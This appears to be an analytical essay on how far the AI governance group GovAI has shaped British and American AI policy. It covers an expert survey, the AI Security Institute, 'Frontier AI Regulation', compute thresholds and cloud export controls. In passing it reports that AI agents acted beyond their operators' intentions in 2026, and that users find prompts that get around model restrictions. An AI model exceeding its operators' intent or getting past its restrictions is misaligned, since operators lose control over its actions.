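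Participants rated up to 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans across a wide range of mental tasks. On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders. Notifying other AI companies was the only practice without majority support, with about 42% in favour. Employees of AI companies, which would have to carry out the practices, agreed more on average than academics or people in civil society.

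The consensus is real, but agreeing was fairly easy because respondents did not have to rank the practices or say what they would give up for them. The median participant finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. Agreeing that a company should commission an audit is much easier than agreeing on who should carry it out, what they may see and whether they can stop a release. Schuett and colleagues chose the participants for their expertise and willingness to take part, so the percentages do not represent AI researchers in general.

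They hoped that companies would check their own practices against the list, and that it would help standards bodies and regulators decide what to require. GovAI later reported that the results had circulated widely among policymakers in the EU and the UK, though this doesn't show that the survey changed a rule. Freund has since led another survey, with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), on who should set risk thresholds for advanced AI. The experts generally agreed that several groups should set them together.

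## GovAI's influence on AI policy in the UK and the US

GovAI has advised officials in the UK and the US, and some of their later actions resemble its recommendations. The resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because governments hear from many advisers and seldom say whose ideas they adopted. A document crediting GovAI, or an account from an official who used its work, would be much stronger evidence, but most of the public evidence comes from GovAI's own reports, the careers of its former staff and the order of events.

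### Britain's AI Safety Summit and the AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). GovAI says it gave British policymakers extensive advice that year. It wrote memos, seconded staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and spoke at the summit.

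GovAI does not list the memos among its outputs for that period, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the government did. GovAI's public advice was a blog post by Garfinkel and Heim, *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which suggested joint statements by governments, commitments from AI companies and further summits. The countries at Bletchley did sign a declaration, companies promised at the next summit, in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks, and more summits followed in Paris and India. This is weak evidence of GovAI's influence, because almost anyone planning a first international meeting on AI safety would have hoped for a joint statement and a second meeting.

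The secondments are better evidence, because a seconded researcher works inside the department and can brief colleagues or draft documents. GovAI described this help as "implementation capacity", which may mean carrying out decisions ministers had already made. It has not said how many people it sent in 2023 or what they worked on. GovAI says team members also spent time at the department and at AISI in 2024. Anderljung had a posting at the Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist, but GovAI does not connect it with the summit.

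The strongest outside evidence concerns Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute and building its technical research. At the end of September 2026, she gave up her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

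The announcement does not mention GovAI, and Leung had worked at OpenAI in between, so GovAI deserves only part of the credit for her expertise. Her career is also better evidence about Open Philanthropy's early grants than its later ones. She was at GovAI in the Oxford years, when it received an unknown share of the money given to FHI, and left before most of the $16.8 million arrived.

AISI would probably exist without GovAI. It grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had plenty of reasons to act, including public warnings from the heads of the leading AI companies that the technology might threaten human survival. GovAI more plausibly affected how quickly the institute found capable staff and what they knew when they arrived.

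The two organisations have stayed close. They published joint research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In November 2024 they ran a conference on companies' safety frameworks, with about 100 participants and 51 accepted papers. A year later, GovAI held an event in London where the speakers included Leung and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the prime minister, sat on the panel. By November 2026 he was one of AISI's directors, according to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). GovAI clearly has access to the people who run British AI policy, but this does not show that it changed their minds.

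### British regulation since the summit

GovAI has had less visible success with legislation. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies building the most powerful models (quoted by oliritchie in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). That October, after Labour won the election, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a workshop on the expected bill.

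GovAI's researchers had already considered how specific such rules should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasted broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities using a set procedure. It argued that regulators should choose a point between the two for each requirement and change it over time. A 2025 GovAI report proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI in Britain.

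Britain still has no such regulator. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that it can access new models before release or that incidents will be disclosed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) described AISI as highly effective and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But it warned that AISI's access was under threat, and that AISI had no legal power to make companies share their models.

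Ministers have been reluctant to legislate while describing the risks as serious. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September about several AI agents that had acted beyond their operators' intentions over the summer, including one incident reported by AISI. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that a few weeks later Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer Breese consulted thought this overstated the law, since copyright owners can sue a developer but training on their work is unlikely to be a crime.

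Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has focused on an international agreement. On 30 November he called on countries to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

The Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no mandatory incident reporting, no power to halt a release and too little protection for whistleblowers. GovAI researchers had discussed most of these ideas in 2023. The committee may have drawn on that work, but the incidents of 2026 gave it more immediate reasons to raise them.

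### The argument of "Frontier AI Regulation"

Many of those ideas appear in the best-known policy paper with GovAI's name on it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, asked how governments should deal with highly capable general-purpose models that could seriously endanger public safety. At the time, most proposals regulated AI according to where people used it, for example in policing or power stations. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why this would not be enough:

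- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly, although researchers dispute how often this happens. Users can also draw out new abilities after release by giving a model extra training or tools, or simply by asking it to reason step by step.
- Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse. People find prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and the same skill can be harmless or harmful depending on context. A model that writes good advertising copy can also write propaganda.
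- Models spread quickly. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMa model that February, users posted the files publicly within a week.

Each problem makes the others worse. If a company releases a model without knowing that it can help design a weapon, criminals may have a copy before anyone finds out. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation should begin while a company is developing a model.

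"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed safety standards covering risk assessments, checks by outside experts, release decisions based on those assessments, and monitoring after release. It argued that regulators would need to know what companies were doing, through mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protections. It also argued that voluntary compliance would probably be too weak, so a supervisory authority might need the power to impose fines.

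The most controversial option was licensing. A company might need government permission to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine, and perhaps also to develop one. Anderljung and colleagues favoured licensing only for the most dangerous activities, and only where weaker measures seemed inadequate. They thought requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified.

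### From the paper to Congress and the law

GovAI points out that experts cited the paper in testimony to both houses of Congress. It links to statements by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who testified to a Senate subcommittee the month the paper came out, and the economist Samuel Hammond, who testified to a House committee that December. It also mentions a citation in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio chaired that report, so the Senate and scientific citations are not independent. The citations show that experts found the paper useful, but not that any legislator changed a bill because of it.

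Witnesses at a Senate hearing in May 2023 had already discussed licensing before the paper was published, and Anderljung and colleagues quoted the head of RAND calling for a licensing regime. Their contribution was to explain what such a regime might involve and when it would be justified.

Congress did not adopt licensing. The closest American laws came from California and New York, which passed them in September and December 2025, respectively. They require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. Both laws overlap with the paper's proposals on disclosure, but neither requires a company to obtain a licence before releasing a model. GovAI planned to study in 2026 how companies could comply with the new state requirements, but it did not claim to have brought them about.

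GovAI shares responsibility for the paper with many others. Only four of the paper's 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation, while seven listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. If the paper did influence American policy, this could have been partly because the companies had their own contacts in government.

The companies' involvement also gave more force to the objection that licensing could protect the largest AI developers from competition, because they can afford lawyers, audits and delays that would put a start-up out of business. These developers may also know more than the regulator and end up steering its decisions. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai who gave feedback on the paper, similarly argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build the best models, and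 that governments should regulate harmful uses instead.

Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen established companies and said governments should counter this. They suggested giving smaller developers subsidies and other help, including a wide range of interests in rule-making, and imposing waiting periods before regulators could take jobs with the companies they had overseen. They also wanted governments to hire enough experts to question what companies told them.

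This reply addresses the cost of compliance better than the concentration of power. California, for example, placed its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares most start-ups. But a licensing authority would still decide who may release the most capable models, and subsidies would not help a company it had wrongly refused. A requirement to publish safety plans carries much less of this risk, though it also gives the government less power to stop a dangerous release.

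### Computing power as a threshold

Laws on frontier AI must define which models they cover. Some duties have to begin before training is finished, so regulators cannot rely only on tests for dangerous abilities. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is a convenient substitute because developers can estimate it in advance, it is roughly related to a model's capabilities, and very few companies can afford the largest amounts.

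For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 10²⁶.

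That was the general threshold in the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training models above it had to tell the federal government about their plans, security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California later used the same figure in its own law.

"Frontier AI Regulation", by Anderljung and colleagues, was published three months before the order and suggested in a footnote that 10²⁶ operations might exceed the training compute of any existing model. This is the closest match between a GovAI text and an American rule. But the paper took the estimate from another source, and 10²⁶ was the first power of ten above the training compute of the largest models of the time, so officials looking for a round number that would cover only future models could easily have chosen it themselves. GovAI's main paper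 on compute thresholds appeared in 2024, too late to have affected the order.

GovAI's researchers have acknowledged another weakness of the threshold, which is that better data and algorithms can produce the same capabilities with less computation. A developer that matched the model above with half as many tokens would need only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations and would escape the requirement. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to refine their definition over time and consider more than compute.

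There is better evidence that RAND, another Open Philanthropy grantee, helped shape the order. Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (2023) that RAND had been closely involved in drafting it, including the reporting requirements. Heim, who later moved from GovAI to RAND, was still at GovAI when Biden signed the order. GovAI says that Heim's work on compute "has shaped AI policy in both the US and UK", but does not name a decision that his work changed.

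### Cloud access to controlled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can still rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Heim and Janet Egan advised the Commerce Department on this gap in the export controls. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), they proposed that cloud companies check who their largest customers are, as banks do, and that these companies keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. They thought this had an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

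GovAI wrote in its report for 2023 that the US government was exploring such measures, and linked to a presidential order from January 2021. That order, issued more than two years before Egan and Heim's paper, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Egan and Heim adapted the idea to frontier AI.

An American rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Like Egan and Heim, the Commerce Department treated rented computing power as a gap in the export controls and concentrated on large users. But the rule relies on licences for the chips, whereas Egan and Heim wanted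 cloud companies to identify and report customers.

No public source shows that GovAI's advice contributed to the rule. Chinese developers' use of overseas data centres was well known by 2026, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access two years earlier.

GovAI's other work with the US government has been mostly technical and can seldom be traced to a decision. In 2023 and early 2024, it responded to consultations on AI accountability, national priorities for AI and risk-management standards. Anton Korinek, an economist affiliated with GovAI, submitted a written statement on jobs to a Senate forum. Garfinkel and Anderljung also met policymakers in Washington. GovAI spent comparatively less time on American policymakers in 2024, when its main contact was the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

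GovAI returned to American policy in 2025 with work on chip exports, labour statistics and data centres. One study found that a large data centre would cost about the same in the United States as in the United Arab Emirates, so cheaper construction or power probably did not explain American companies' interest in building in the Emirates. The finding could help officials negotiating over data centres, but GovAI's report for the year does not identify any who used it.

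### Press criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence

Since 2023, journalists have questioned whether Open Philanthropy's money gave one view of AI risk too much weight in government. Critics complained that officials were hearing a great deal about future catastrophes and too little about discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI was already causing. Some also suspected that licensing and similar remedies would suit the leading AI companies.

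The main articles focused on organisations other than GovAI. Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* (Politico, 2023) examined effective altruism's connections with the British government's AI taskforce. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which used Open Philanthropy's money to fund fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. His later article was about RAND.

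Horizon replied that it did not ask its fellows to promote particular policies, and Open Philanthropy said that Horizon chose the fellows and their placements. RAND defended the independence of its research. These replies address direct instructions from a funder, but the critics also worried about selection. Even if a programme lets its fellows say what they like, it can fill offices with people who share a concern about catastrophe, because those are the people who apply.

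The criticism about selection could apply to GovAI too. It trains people who are already interested in advanced AI, sends some of them into government, and depends heavily on the same funder. "Frontier AI Regulation" thanks Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, both then at Open Philanthropy, for feedback, so the funder's staff could comment on a grantee's policy proposals before officials read them. Asking knowledgeable people to comment on a draft is normal, and nothing suggests that either of them dictated the paper's conclusions.

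Open Philanthropy's defenders can point out that concern about catastrophic risk did not depend on its grants. Bengio and the heads of several AI companies expressed it publicly, and by 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was citing warnings from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. Trump also revoked Biden's order, and Britain has not passed the binding rules that Labour promised, which suggests that the funder's network does not control policy. The critics have a stronger case about 2023, when few officials knew much about frontier AI and Open Philanthropy was already funding many of the people who could advise them.
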